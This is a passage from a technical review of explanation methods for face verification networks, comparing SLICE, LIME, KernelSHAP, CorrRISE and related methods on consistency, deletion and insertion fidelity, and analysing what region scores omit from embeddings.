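They calculate the sign entropy of each superpixel across independent runs and average it over the superpixels. For the second factor, they compare the rankings from every pair of runs. An average entropy of 0.2 and a rank similarity of 0.8 give (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64. An entropy of 0.36 with identical rankings also gives 0.64, so it helps to see the two factors separately.

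The rank similarity is a rank-biased overlap, which compares the top region of two rankings, then the top two, the top three and so on, with decreasing weight. Bora and colleagues chose a setting that gives agreement on the top region a weight of 0.8, the top two 0.16 and the top three 0.032, so the score depends mostly on whether two runs put the same region first. On a face, this could penalise a harmless tie. If the left and right eyes are equally important and swap first and second place at random, while every other region keeps its place, two runs have a similarity of 1 half the time and 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.6.

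### Results on pets and everyday objects

Bora and colleagues randomly chose 50 images from each of two datasets, Oxford-IIIT Pets and PASCAL VOC 2007 (whose images show everyday objects). They explained the predictions of two ImageNet classifiers, Inception V3 and ResNet50, running each method 20 times. They wrote their own version of LIME and used the published code for BayLIME, with a prior from Grad-CAM. Knab and colleagues found that papers comparing a new LIME variant with earlier ones often use S-LIME or BayLIME because code for both is available.

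The researchers also tested the blur without the elimination step, and the elimination step with black patches, to see how much each component contributed. The supplement to *SLICE* gives the median amount by which the full method was more consistent than each alternative, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| SLICE compared with | Pets, Inception V3 | Pets, ResNet50 | VOC, Inception V3 | VOC, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
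| LIME | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| BayLIME | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Elimination only | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Blur only | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

These differences are large, and SLICE was more consistent than LIME and BayLIME on at least 49 of the 50 images in every column. A vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, gave similar results. In the Egyptian cat example, BayLIME's signs did not change over four runs, but its ranking still varied.

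The measure may favour SLICE because it penalises superpixels whose sign changes between runs, and SLICE removes those superpixels. Suppose an image has ten superpixels, six with a sign entropy of 0 and four with 0.9, and the rank similarity is 0.7. The average entropy is 0.36 and the consistency is 0.45. If a method leaves the four unstable superpixels out of its explanation, and the average covers only the rest, consistency rises to 0.7, although the explanation reveals nothing new about the model. The measure may also miss disagreement about which regions belong in the explanation. If SLICE drops a region in ten runs and marks it as positive in the other ten, the region never changes sign, but a reader would see it in only half of the explanations.

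The ablation suggests that most of the gain comes from the blur and only a small part from the elimination step. With ResNet50, adding elimination to the blur raised consistency by a median of just 0.01 or 0.02. With Inception V3, it added a substantial amount, about 0.2. Elimination without blur, however, remained more than 0.5 below the full method in every case.

This is expected if the blur makes the regions' effects nearly additive, since LIME's runs disagree only because its linear surrogate doesn't fit the model's output exactly. Two people who run SLICE on the same photograph will mostly get the same map, which is an improvement. But LIME and SLICE differ in both how they hide a region and how they calculate its weight, so the comparison does not show that SLICE estimates the effect of a missing region more reliably.

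SLICE also took about four times as long per image as LIME (89 seconds against 19 with Inception V3, and 45 against 12 with ResNet50). Four times as many masks would halve LIME's standard errors, so a comparison at equal running time would have been fairer. *BELIEF* (2025), by the same researchers, replaces the separate elimination step with a prior on the coefficients that discourages uncertain signs. It reports consistency and fidelity comparable to SLICE's in much less time.

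### Fidelity and the 2025 reproduction

Bora and colleagues also claim that SLICE has higher fidelity. Their main test uses the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a variant of deletion and insertion. For deletion, the experimenter perturbs superpixels in order of claimed importance and averages the resulting drops in class probability. A negative result means the probability moved in the opposite direction from what the explanation implied.

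They estimated the chance of a negative score from the distribution of results. It was 32 to 57 per cent for LIME, 23 to 64 per cent for BayLIME, and at most 5.5 per cent for SLICE, depending on the dataset, the network and the direction of the test. The differences in the scores were statistically significant but small, with a median advantage for SLICE of 0.001 to 0.01 in class probability. Bora and colleagues attribute the small size of the differences to the mild blur.

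The comparison favors SLICE, because the experimenters perturbed the superpixels with SLICE's own blur. SLICE had fitted its coefficients to the effects of that blur, while LIME and BayLIME had fitted theirs to the effects of black patches. LIME may have done poorly only because blur and black patches affect a network differently. SLICE also did better in conventional deletion and insertion tests, by medians of 0.002 to 0.019, though LIME did better on up to 14 of the 50 images in the insertion test. Bora and colleagues leave the reliability of fidelity measures to future work.

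In *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on the same two datasets and added MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME, but they dispute that it has higher fidelity. LIME often had a higher ground truth overlap, meaning its maps agreed better with the outlines of the objects in the photographs. They also designed an alternative AOPC test to compare the methods fairly, and they published their code.

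The overlap result contradicts one of the original arguments for SLICE. The supplement to *SLICE* points out that, in a single example photograph, SLICE's positive superpixels all lay on the cat, while those of LIME and BayLIME sometimes fell on the background. The reproduction suggests that this example was not typical.

However, overlap with an object is weak evidence of fidelity, since a classifier may rely on the background, so the reproduction doesn't establish that LIME is more faithful than SLICE. It does remove much of the reason to believe SLICE is more faithful, because SLICE's original advantage was small, came partly from a test that favoured it, and did not carry over to a different measure. Ground truth overlap isn't available for face comparisons.

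Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also propose GRID-LIME, which divides the picture into a regular grid instead of superpixels. They report that it is more stable than LIME and remains computationally efficient. Guidotti and colleagues had earlier proposed four LIME variants that use grids. Grids may suit faces better than most subjects. A seven-by-seven grid divides an aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels into 49 cells of 16 by 16 pixels, and a given cell covers roughly the same part of every frontal face. Analysts could then compare maps across photographs, which is difficult with superpixels. However, a cell border may run through an eye.

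### SLICE with a matching score

None of these experiments involved face recognition, although Terhörst also works in that field and co-wrote the study of per-person classifiers with Groß and Heindorf. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists three publications by Bora, none with a title about faces. The index does not cover every biometrics conference, so an application to face pairs may exist elsewhere.

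SLICE needs only masks and scores, so an analyst can replace the class probability with the cosine similarity between the masked probe and the intact gallery image. Subtracting the threshold from every score does not change the signs of the coefficients. Masking the gallery image instead gives a second map, and SLICE may drop different regions from it.

The surrogate has to be fitted to a continuous score. Suppose a pair scores 0.70, the threshold is 0.5, and blurring never lowers the score below 0.69. The system accepts every blurred version, so a surrogate fitted to the yes-or-no decision would give every region a coefficient of zero.

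SLICE would be poorly suited to explaining the similarity between a masked image and its own original, which Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues explained with LIME, because the effects of blurring different regions do not simply add up, however weak the blur is. Suppose blurring one region turns the probe's embedding by one degree and blurring a second region turns it by another degree in the same direction. The similarity to the original falls by 0.00015 after the first change and by 0.00061 after both, four times as much. Weak blur can, however, make the effects on a pair's score nearly additive. In the earlier example, the probe's embedding starts at 16 degrees from Anna's. If the same two changes turn it away from hers, the similarity to Anna falls by 0.005 after the first and by 0.010 after both, about twice as much.

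The blur settings would also need checking. A 112-pixel face crop is much smaller than Inception V3's 299-pixel input, so a one-pixel blur removes relatively more detail. Even so, blur strengths that suit an object classifier may barely change a face matcher's score.

In identification, SLICE may choose a different blur and drop different regions for each candidate, so subtracting Ben's coefficients from Anna's may no longer explain her lead over him. The analyst would have to run SLICE on the difference between their scores.

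SLICE may also drop most of the face when it explains a rejected pair of photographs of different people, because each region may have only a small effect on an already low score. The nearly empty map would correctly show that few regions had a clear effect, but an examiner could easily take it to mean that the two faces do not differ in the dropped regions.

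## Masking tests of whether the highlighted regions matter

SLICE's maps hardly change from run to run, but a repeatable map can still mark regions that don't affect the matcher's output. Masking tests check for this by altering the marked regions and recording how the output changes. LIME has usually done worse in these tests than methods designed for pairs of faces, although the rankings depend a good deal on the masking method.

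### Deletion and insertion for pairs of faces

Deletion and insertion began as tests for image classifiers. Lu and colleagues adapted them to verification in the paper that introduced their own method, CorrRISE. For deletion, they sort the pixels of every test image by the importance the explanation map assigns them, mask the top few per cent, and run the verification test again. They repeat this with larger shares, plot accuracy against the share of pixels masked, and take the area under the curve as the score. For insertion, they start from blank images and add pixels in the same order. With a good map, accuracy falls quickly in deletion and rises quickly in insertion, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are better.

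Lu and colleagues used only genuine pairs, so accuracy is the share of pairs the system accepts. Suppose the system accepts every pair at first, 40 per cent when a quarter of the pixels are removed, 10 per cent when half are removed, and none from three quarters onwards. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25, or a deletion score of 25. With a worse map, the system might still accept 60 per cent of pairs with a quarter of the pixels removed and 20 per cent with half removed, for a score of 32.5.

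The masking tests depend only on how a map ranks the pixels by weight. A map that gives the eyes, nose and mouth weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets the same scores as one that gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.01, so the tests cannot show whether the sizes of the weights are right.

*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* measures the similarity score instead of the accuracy. If masking lowers a pair's score from 0.70 to 0.55 and the threshold is 0.5, this test shows a drop that the test by Lu and colleagues misses, because the pair is still above the threshold. A similarity curve is therefore more sensitive, but a fall in similarity may never affect a decision.

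As printed, Lu and colleagues' procedure masks every image in the test set, so both photographs in a pair lose pixels. This can create the false similarity that they avoid when making their maps. Once all the pixels are gone, both images are blank and identical, so their similarity score is 1 and the system accepts the pair again.

### Methods designed for face pairs

Lu and colleagues compare LIME with three methods that also work by masking.

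**MinusPlus.** Mery and Morris move a soft-edged circular mask across the probe in steps of eight pixels and record how far the matching score falls at each position. In a greedy version, they leave the most damaging mask in place and repeat the search. They also run both versions in reverse, starting from a black image and revealing one circle at a time. They prefer the map they get by rescaling and averaging the four results, which Lu and colleagues test under the name MinusPlus.

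Combining removal with addition helps when evidence overlaps. In the earlier system that needs only one visible eye, hiding either eye changes nothing, but revealing either eye on a blank face raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8. The average of the two effects is 0.2 for each eye, the same as its Shapley value. (With more than two regions, this average generally differs from the Shapley value.)

xFace, described by Knoche, Teepe and colleagues (2023) in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, replaces random masks with a systematic scan. It slides square patches 7, 14 and 28 pixels wide across a 112 by 112 crop in steps of five pixels. It counts an area as similar if covering it moves the two embeddings apart, and as dissimilar if covering it moves them closer together. One variant covers one image at a time, another covers the same place in both, and a third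 compares every covered version of the first image with every covered version of the second.

In one sensitivity study, the size of the masking patch strongly affected the map, but its shape hardly mattered. Black patches gave the weakest map, while grey, white and noisy patches gave maps similar to one another.

In CorrRISE, Lu and colleagues place ten patches of 30 by 30 pixels at random on one image of a pair and compare it with the intact version of the other. They repeat this with 500 different masks, then calculate the Pearson correlation between each pixel's visibility and the matching score. They mark pixels with a positive correlation as similar and those with a negative correlation as dissimilar.

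The masks are coarse, since a single patch covers 7 per cent of a 112 by 112 crop. They may also cover the crop unevenly. If every patch has to lie wholly inside the crop, about three quarters of the masks hide a given pixel near the middle, but only about one in 700 hides a given corner pixel, so the correlations near the corners would be based on almost no data.

As a basic check, Lu and colleagues applied CorrRISE to a network with random parameters, and the maps became meaningless. CorrRISE therefore responds to the network and doesn't just highlight the middle of the picture.

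### How LIME compares

In *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) tested six explanation methods on an ArcFace network. They used photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a version with larger differences in pose (CPLFW), and one with larger differences in age (CALFW). The table gives the scores in per cent. xSSAB and their own method, FGGB, both use gradients inside the network.

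| Test | LIME | MinusPlus | xFace | xSSAB | CorrRISE | FGGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, LFW | 35.82 | 29.64 | 25.73 | 25.98 | 24.51 | 24.18 |
| Deletion, CPLFW | 27.61 | 24.63 | 21.82 | 23.00 | 20.01 | 20.25 |
| Deletion, CALFW | 34.21 | 29.06 | 24.61 | 26.09 | 24.30 | 24.27 |
| Insertion, LFW | 80.76 | 83.28 | 86.79 | 84.49 | 86.80 | 86.28 |
| Insertion, CPLFW | 71.46 | 69.27 | 75.27 | 72.20 | 77.07 | 74.61 |
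| Insertion, CALFW | 78.40 | 79.57 | 83.24 | 80.25 | 83.23 | 81.88 |

LIME has the worst deletion score on all three datasets and the worst insertion score on two. On LFW it is 11 points behind CorrRISE in deletion and 6 points behind in insertion. Superpixels may account for part of the gap, because LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same weight and its map therefore doesn't show which of those pixels to remove first. A method that found the right regions but blurred their boundaries would lose points.

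The order in the middle of the ranking is uncertain. In their earlier comparison, which also used an ArcFace network, Lu and colleagues gave xFace a deletion score of 35.21 on LFW, almost ten points worse than in the table above. MinusPlus beat xFace on every dataset, whereas the later study found the reverse. LIME also beat xFace on CPLFW and on a set of partly covered faces. One known difference is that the later study blurs every map before scoring it, to avoid penalising gradient methods for their scattered points. LIME was well behind CorrRISE in both studies.

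The scores of the two leading methods, FGGB and CorrRISE, are even closer. In the paper that proposes FGGB, FGGB has a slightly lower deletion score on LFW than CorrRISE, 24.18 against 24.51, where lower is better. In the longer paper on CorrRISE by Lu and colleagues, CorrRISE has the lower score, 23.37 against 25.67. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so differences of one or two points are probably weak evidence about the methods.

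CorrRISE's lead over LIME doesn't come from using more masks. In the longer paper, CorrRISE's deletion score on LFW was 24.76 with 100 masks and 23.35 with 1,500. Even with 100 masks, it was about 11 points ahead of LIME.

### Rejected pairs and identification

Lu and colleagues left LIME out of their test on rejected pairs because the adaptation they used, from Mery's software, does not map dissimilar regions. LIME itself can show these regions if an analyst displays its negative coefficients.

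CorrRISE does produce dissimilarity maps, but they performed poorly. For pairs of different people, accuracy is the share of pairs the system rejects, so removing the dissimilar regions should lower it. On LFW, the deletion score was 79.64 for CorrRISE and 44.99 for FGGB. Lu and colleagues explain that two different faces already have a low matching score, so covering part of one face changes the score very little.

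They propose a remedy that makes such changes easier to see. For every mask, they paste the hidden part of the probe into the gallery image and compare the result with the gallery image itself. If the pasted part is very different, this score falls well below 1. They combine it with the usual masked score, giving it the weight

λ = (s − 1) / (s + 1)

where s is the matching score of the original pair. For a pair that scores 0.2, λ is −0.67, and for a nearly perfect match it is close to zero. The remedy lowered CorrRISE's deletion score on LFW from 79.64 to 63.65, still well above FGGB's.

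Even the better scores are hard to interpret because the test masks both photographs. The rejection rate may fall because the photographs now share black areas, rather than because dissimilar regions were removed.

Lu and colleagues also adapted deletion and insertion to identification. They compute maps between the probe and its top matches in the gallery, average the probe's maps, and remove or add the probe's pixels in the order given by the average. The score is how often the right person still ranks first. On the IJB-C dataset, LIME scored 21.29 in deletion and 59.50 in insertion, while CorrRISE scored 14.30 in deletion and 64.81 in insertion. The averaged map describes what the probe shares with all its top matches, including the wrong ones, so it can score well without showing why the search ranked one person above another.

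### The missing baselines

Removing a large part of a face lowers a recognition model's confidence, whichever part it is. *Explainable Face Recognition via Improved Localization* (2025) removed the 20 per cent of each image that its maps ranked highest, and the model's confidence fell by an average of 62.33 per cent. With random maps, it fell by 42.50 per cent, more than two thirds as much. The model's prediction changed for 51.36 per cent of images with the study's maps and 29.73 per cent with random ones.

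The tables by Lu and colleagues include no random map, so it is unclear how much better than chance LIME's 35.82 is. A fixed map of the middle of the face would be an even more useful comparison, both here and in the work of Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues. Lu and colleagues describe the similarity maps of MinusPlus, xFace and CorrRISE as too centralised, and Mery and Morris found rings around the middle of the face for the deep networks they tested.

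Averages also hide individual failures. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* reports that xFace came closest on average to the network it proposes, but scored no better than chance on some images. Someone who has to explain one disputed match cannot tell from the average whether the map for that match is one of the failures.

### LIME and KernelSHAP on the same faces

The comparisons by Lu and colleagues do not include SHAP, but *Less is More* (2024) has both LIME and KernelSHAP among its baselines. Its method, SMDL-Attribution, divides an image into patches and builds an explanation by repeatedly adding the patch that most improves a measure of the whole selection. HyperAI's public leaderboard *Image Attribution On Vggface2* lists the scores for an ArcFace network on the VGGFace2 dataset. They run from 0 to 1 and are not comparable with the percentages above.

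| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.3103 | 0.4733 |
| LIME | 0.2119 | 0.6185 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.2034 | 0.6132 |
| RISE | 0.1375 | 0.6530 |
| SMDL-Attribution | 0.1304 | 0.6705 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0749 | 0.5399 |

LIME and KernelSHAP perform almost equally well, with KernelSHAP slightly better in deletion and LIME slightly better in insertion. RISE, the random-masking method from which CorrRISE developed, outperforms both. LIME clearly outperformed KernelSHAP in the occlusion test by Doh and colleagues, but that study used the two methods to explain different outputs. These masking tests therefore give little reason to prefer LIME or KernelSHAP over the other for faces.

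Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, has by far the best deletion score but the second-worst insertion score. If its maps marked the pixels the network relies on, adding them to a blank image should restore the output quickly. The scores probably differ because gradient methods tend to mark scattered points. Blacking these out covers the face with specks, which may disrupt the network's output wherever they fall, but those points alone on a blank image don't form a face. Lu and colleagues blurred their maps to reduce this imbalance.

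A follow-up with the same main title, *Less is More* (2025), reports a deletion score 45.8 per cent better than its predecessor's on VGGFace2, but an insertion score only 2.0 per cent better. A large improvement in the deletion score alone should not count as strong evidence of higher fidelity.

### A test with a known answer

Williford and colleagues avoid blacked-out faces by using an inpainting program, which fills a chosen area with newly generated content. They took 561 photographs of 95 people and replaced one region at a time. The eight regions included the nose, the mouth, the eyebrows and each eye. They then formed 3,648 triplets, each consisting of a probe, another photograph of the same person, and an altered copy of that second photograph. Since the second photograph and its copy differ only in the replaced region, any difference in how well they match the probe must come from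 that region.

Changing a person's nose in an image does not always make a network treat the face as a different identity. The researchers therefore also altered the same region of the probe, and kept a triplet only if the network distinguished the two identities, matching the original probe to the original identity and the altered probe to the altered identity at a threshold with a false match rate of one in 10,000. For one network, ResNet-101, only 543 of the 3,648 triplets passed.

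Williford and colleagues score a map by replacing its highest-ranked pixels in the probe with the corresponding pixels of the altered probe. Pixels outside the edited region are the same in both versions, so replacing them has no effect. They count how often the blended probe switches to the altered identity, and what share of the unaltered pixels the map had wrongly selected by then. A good map produces many switches while selecting few unaltered pixels.

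Williford and colleagues tested five methods, all of which need access to the network's internals. With 1 per cent of the unaltered pixels wrongly selected, their masking method, DISE, switched 43.8 per cent of the probes for ResNet-101. Excitation backprop, an existing method that traces activity back through the network, switched 14.3 per cent. For altered eyebrows, DISE switched 72.3 per cent and Subtree EBP, their other new method, switched 6.5 per cent. They explain that the network does not represent eyebrows separately from eyes, which limits a method based on its internal activity, whereas a mask can cover the eyebrows alone. On a shallower network, LightCNN, Subtree EBP did better than DISE.

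These results support using masking to locate differences between faces, but the tests did not include LIME or SHAP. Either method would have to explain why the probe matches the genuine photograph better than the altered copy does. A map of only the probe's similarity to the genuine photograph might correctly rank the eyes as most important and still fail the test because the researchers had changed the nose.

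The known answer also applies only to an artificial rival who is identical everywhere else, while real rivals differ from the right person in many places at once. Lu and colleagues add that making such a dataset takes a lot of work because someone has to edit thousands of images.

Knoche and colleagues tried a simpler version by copying part of one photograph into the same place in the other. They copied the eyes in one pair, half the face in another, and one eye and the mouth in a third. xFace marked the copied parts as similar and the rest as dissimilar in all three pairs, though least clearly in the third. Three examples are too few to show how often the method succeeds, but the test takes little effort, and researchers could run it on LIME and SHAP with any matcher.

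### One mask for each person

A pair map may mark something that matters in only two photographs, but hiding a person's identity requires regions that matter in all of that person's photographs. *Faces in Focus* (Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods for finding such regions, but not LIME. Three of the methods use activity inside the network (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM), and two use random masks (CorrRISE and S-RISE, an earlier method).

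One set of experiments averaged the explanation maps from all pairs of each person's photographs, then masked the same top-ranked pixels in every photograph of that person and measured how often the system still recognised them. The experiments covered LFW, CALFW and CPLFW, and filled the masked pixels in five ways: black, white, random values, the average value and a blurred copy. The LFW tests used the 1,680 people with at least two photographs.

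The seven networks were two versions of FaceNet, three IResNets of different depths trained on real faces, and two IResNet50s trained on synthetic faces. The table gives the LFW accuracy for one network of each kind with black masks, before the researchers tuned the methods.

| Method | FaceNet (real faces), 1% masked | FaceNet, 5% masked | IResNet50 (synthetic faces), 1% masked | IResNet50, 5% masked |
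|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.549 | 0.540 | 0.951 | 0.944 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.942 | 0.935 |
| S-RISE | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| CorrRISE | 0.955 | 0.848 | 0.931 | 0.791 |
| LayerCAM | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.952 | 0.951 |

On FaceNet, masking the 1 per cent of pixels that Grad-CAM++ ranked highest cut accuracy from 0.965 to 0.549, while masking the top 1 per cent from CorrRISE cut it only to 0.955. On the network trained on synthetic faces, CorrRISE and the other random-mask method both reduced accuracy more than Grad-CAM++ did.

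For each of the three activity-based methods, Borsukiewicz and colleagues next chose the best network layer and loss function for calculating the gradients behind the maps. These choices had a large effect. With Grad-CAM++, average LFW accuracy after masking was 0.826 using the last convolutional layer and 0.639 using the one before it. They kept the published settings for the random-mask methods because tuning would have taken too much computation. In the final comparison, which also applied each network's masks to the other six, average accuracy on LFW was 0.622 with Grad-CAM++, 0.851 with Grad-CAM, 0.945 with S-RISE, 0.954 with CorrRISE and 0.958 with LayerCAM. Part of Grad-CAM++'s larger accuracy drop comes from the tuning, because the researchers selected settings by the same kind of drop they then used to compare the methods.

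Masks often worked as well on other networks as on the one that produced them. On CPLFW, Grad-CAM++ masks from the FaceNet version in the table left all seven networks with accuracy below 0.15. They reduced the accuracy of the synthetic-face IResNet50 in the table to 0.042, although that network's own masks left it at 0.759. The network had therefore seemed resistant to masking because its own maps missed the vulnerable pixels. The transfer is useful for protecting privacy, but it weakens the case for these maps as explanations of a particular network, because a mask that disables all seven reveals little about how any one of them differs from the rest.

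Some of the figures are odd. With Grad-CAM, masking 0.5 per cent of the pixels cut FaceNet's accuracy to 0.747, but masking 5 per cent cut it only to 0.740. The average may combine people whom the system no longer recognises at all with people whom the mask barely affects. It would be worth inspecting the masks and counting the pixels each one covers before relying on the result. The researchers' published code should make this easy.

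### Why the two rankings disagree

Grad-CAM++ did badly in the pair test by Lu and colleagues. In their first comparison, its deletion score on LFW was 46.40, against 23.29 for CorrRISE, where lower is better. In the test by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, Grad-CAM++ came first and CorrRISE next to last. Both results can be right, because a region that determines the result of one comparison may not determine the results of others.

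Suppose three pairs of Anna's photographs each score 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. Masking her left eye lowers the first pair's score by 0.5 but doesn't change the other two, where that eye is in shadow. Masking her nose lowers all three scores by 0.15. A map for the first pair should therefore rank the eye above the nose, and the eye still ranks higher when the three maps are averaged, by 0.17 to 0.15. But masking the nose makes the system reject all three pairs, while masking the eye makes it reject only the first.

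The tests also reward different degrees of precision. Lu and colleagues average over every stage from an intact face to an empty one, while Borsukiewicz and colleagues mask 1 per cent of the pixels in their main comparison. In a 112 by 112 crop that is 125 pixels, about a seventh of a CorrRISE patch. With patches this large, CorrRISE can find the right part of the face but has little basis for choosing the most important 125 pixels within it.

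Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that methods built to explain pairs cannot capture what is consistent across a person's photographs. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because it also varies the amount of tuning and the precision of the maps. Whatever the cause, an examiner who has to explain one match should give more weight to the pair test, which is closer to their task.

The success of Grad-CAM++ is surprising for another reason. Methods of this family compute a coarse map inside the network and enlarge it to the size of the photograph, assuming that each cell depends on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther tested this assumption on face networks and found that it roughly held for a shallow one, but in deeper networks, cells at the top of the map depended on the middle of the face. An enlarged map can therefore mark the wrong region as important, even though the method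 scores well on some networks.

### What happens when a face has a hole in it

Masking part of a face can lower the matching score because it removes evidence or because the network reacts to the mask itself. Black squares on faces are rare in ordinary photographs, and a network may respond to them differently than to a face whose nose is merely hard to see. One control is to put the same mask on a less informative region. If a black patch lowers the score by 0.20 on the nose and by 0.08 on the forehead, the nose probably matters more. However, the 0.12 difference may not reflect only the evidence from the nose, because a patch there may also disrupt how the network processes the eyes and mouth.

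Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared different fillings for the masked regions. In the untuned test at 1 per cent, average accuracy with Grad-CAM++ masks was between 0.767 and 0.771 for black, white, random and average-value fillings, but 0.966 for blur. The similar results for the first four show that the effect does not depend on the colour black. However, all four can create abrupt edges, and blur removes so little from a small area that the network may still have had enough information to recognise the face. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of losing information from the effect of adding an artificial patch.

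The test can also resemble the method too closely. CorrRISE covers parts of the face with black patches and finds the pixels whose visibility correlates with a high matching score. The deletion test then masks those pixels and measures the same matcher's response, so a good result shows that the map predicts the effect of further masking. Bora and colleagues gave SLICE a similar advantage when they tested it with the same blur it uses to generate explanations. In the longer study by Lu and colleagues, CorrRISE had a deletion score of 23.37 on LFW with black patches, 23.96 with random values and 24.61 with Gaussian ones. The differences are small, but they are in the direction expected if a method gains from using the same kind of mask as the test.

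Photographs of faces that are really covered would be a fairer test, because the matcher would be responding to the kind of faces it processes in use, and the covering would not depend on the method that made the map. The AR Face dataset, which Zhang and Günther use in their experiments, includes people wearing sunglasses or a scarf over the mouth. Researchers could compute maps from the uncovered photographs, use them to predict whether sunglasses or a scarf would lower each person's matching score more, and check the predictions against the covered photographs. Lighting and expression would have to stay much the same, and researchers could test only the regions that people actually cover.

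## What the mathematics of a region score leaves out of the embedding

Masking tests can show whether a map ranked the right region first, but not what the network compared in that region, because the map has only one number for it. The formulas for LIME and SHAP show what that number can contain, which is the same whether the map is perfect or noisy.

### What LIME's coefficients converge to

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, for any model with bounded output, LIME's coefficients approach fixed limits as the number of masks grows. The proof is little help in choosing a sample size, because the number of masks it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷.

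The limits are simplest for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value xᵤ by a weight aᵤ and adds up the results. The coefficient of superpixel J is then

β(J) = Σ aᵤ (xᵤ − rᵤ), summed over the pixels u in J

where rᵤ is the value that replaces the pixel when LIME hides it. The kernel width has no effect here, but the replacement colour does. Suppose a superpixel has two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.6 and weights 2 and 1. With black filling, its coefficient is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. With mean-colour filling, it is 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A patch of perfectly even skin gets zero with mean-colour filling, however large the weights, because the filling leaves it unchanged.

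Although a face matcher is not linear in its pixels, a smooth model is roughly linear over short distances, so Garreau and Mardaoui approximated LIME's coefficients with integrated gradients. This method averages the slope of the output with respect to each pixel along a straight path from the replacement image to the original, then multiplies that average by the change in the pixel. They summed the results within each superpixel and compared the top five with LIME's top five.

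For a network with one hidden layer, the two lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.99. For three deep networks tested on ordinary photographs, the index was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with about 0.05 for a random list. The exact coefficients differed considerably. A LIME map of a deep face matcher is therefore probably only loosely related to the score's average sensitivity to each region.

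### One number from hundreds of dimensions

Ridge-regression LIME calculates its coefficients by multiplying the column of scores y by a matrix. This matrix, H, depends on the masks, their weights and the penalty, but not on the scores, so β̂ = Hy. If the gallery image stays fixed and the embeddings have 512 dimensions, the score of the probe under mask z is

s(z) = g₁p₁(z) + g₂p₂(z) + … + g₅₁₂p₅₁₂(z)

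where g and p(z) are the two embeddings after scaling to length one. The column y is therefore a weighted sum of 512 columns. Column yₖ lists the kth coordinate of the probe's embedding under every mask. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so

β̂ = g₁Hy₁ + g₂Hy₂ + … + g₅₁₂Hy₅₁₂

Each Hyₖ is the explanation an analyst would get by running LIME on coordinate k alone. Shapley values satisfy the linearity axiom, so a region's value for the matching score is likewise the sum of its values for the coordinates, each multiplied by gₖ. KernelSHAP's estimates also have this property if every run uses the same sampled coalitions and no feature selection.

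A region's score is thus the sum of 512 contributions. With 75 superpixels, the map reduces 38,400 contributions to 75 sums. This follows from the formulas alone, so it applies to any network that compares embeddings this way. More masks or a more stable variant of LIME would make the sums more precise but would not separate them into their parts. A sum of zero can also result from hundreds of changes that cancel out.

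In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) use the same identity to save computing time when finding which pixels matter to a vector whose coordinates have no labels. They explain a single number, the dot product of the original image's vector with the altered image's vector. Because the explanation method is linear, this gives the same result as the slower process of making one map per coordinate and adding the maps, each weighted by the coordinate's value.

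The identity fails if LIME first selects features with the lasso, as Ribeiro and colleagues proposed. Suppose a region contributes 0.30 through one dimension and −0.25 through another, and the lasso drops any region whose coefficient has an absolute value below 0.1. LIME keeps the region when run on each dimension separately, and the two coefficients add up to 0.05, but it drops the region when run on the total score because 0.05 is below the threshold. SLICE's elimination step can break the identity in the same way. Both steps still leave at most one number per region, so neither restores the lost detail.

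### Two comparisons behind one map

Suppose a face has two regions, the eyes and the mouth, and the gallery embedding is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The next table gives the probe's embedding under each mask for two networks, A and B. Every embedding has length one, apart from rounding.

| Visible regions | Embedding, network A | Embedding, network B | Matching score, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
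| eyes | (0.42, 0, 0.91) | (0.85, −0.42, 0.32) | 0.3 |
| mouth | (0, 0.42, 0.91) | (−0.42, 0.85, 0.32) | 0.3 |
| eyes and mouth | (0.42, 0.42, 0.80) | (0.42, 0.42, 0.80) | 0.6 |

The two networks' scores are identical under every mask, so LIME, SHAP and plain occlusion all produce the same map for both, with 0.3 for each region, even though the contributions behind the map differ.

| Contribution to the score | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Region total |
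|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, eyes | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Network A, mouth | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Network B, eyes | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Network B, mouth | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In network A, each region supports the match through its own dimension, while in network B, each region supports the match through one dimension and opposes it through the other. Reporting the total for each dimension as well would not distinguish the networks, because those totals are also 0.3 and 0.3 in both. For 75 regions and 512 dimensions, the region and dimension totals together place only 586 independent constraints on the 38,400 individual contributions.

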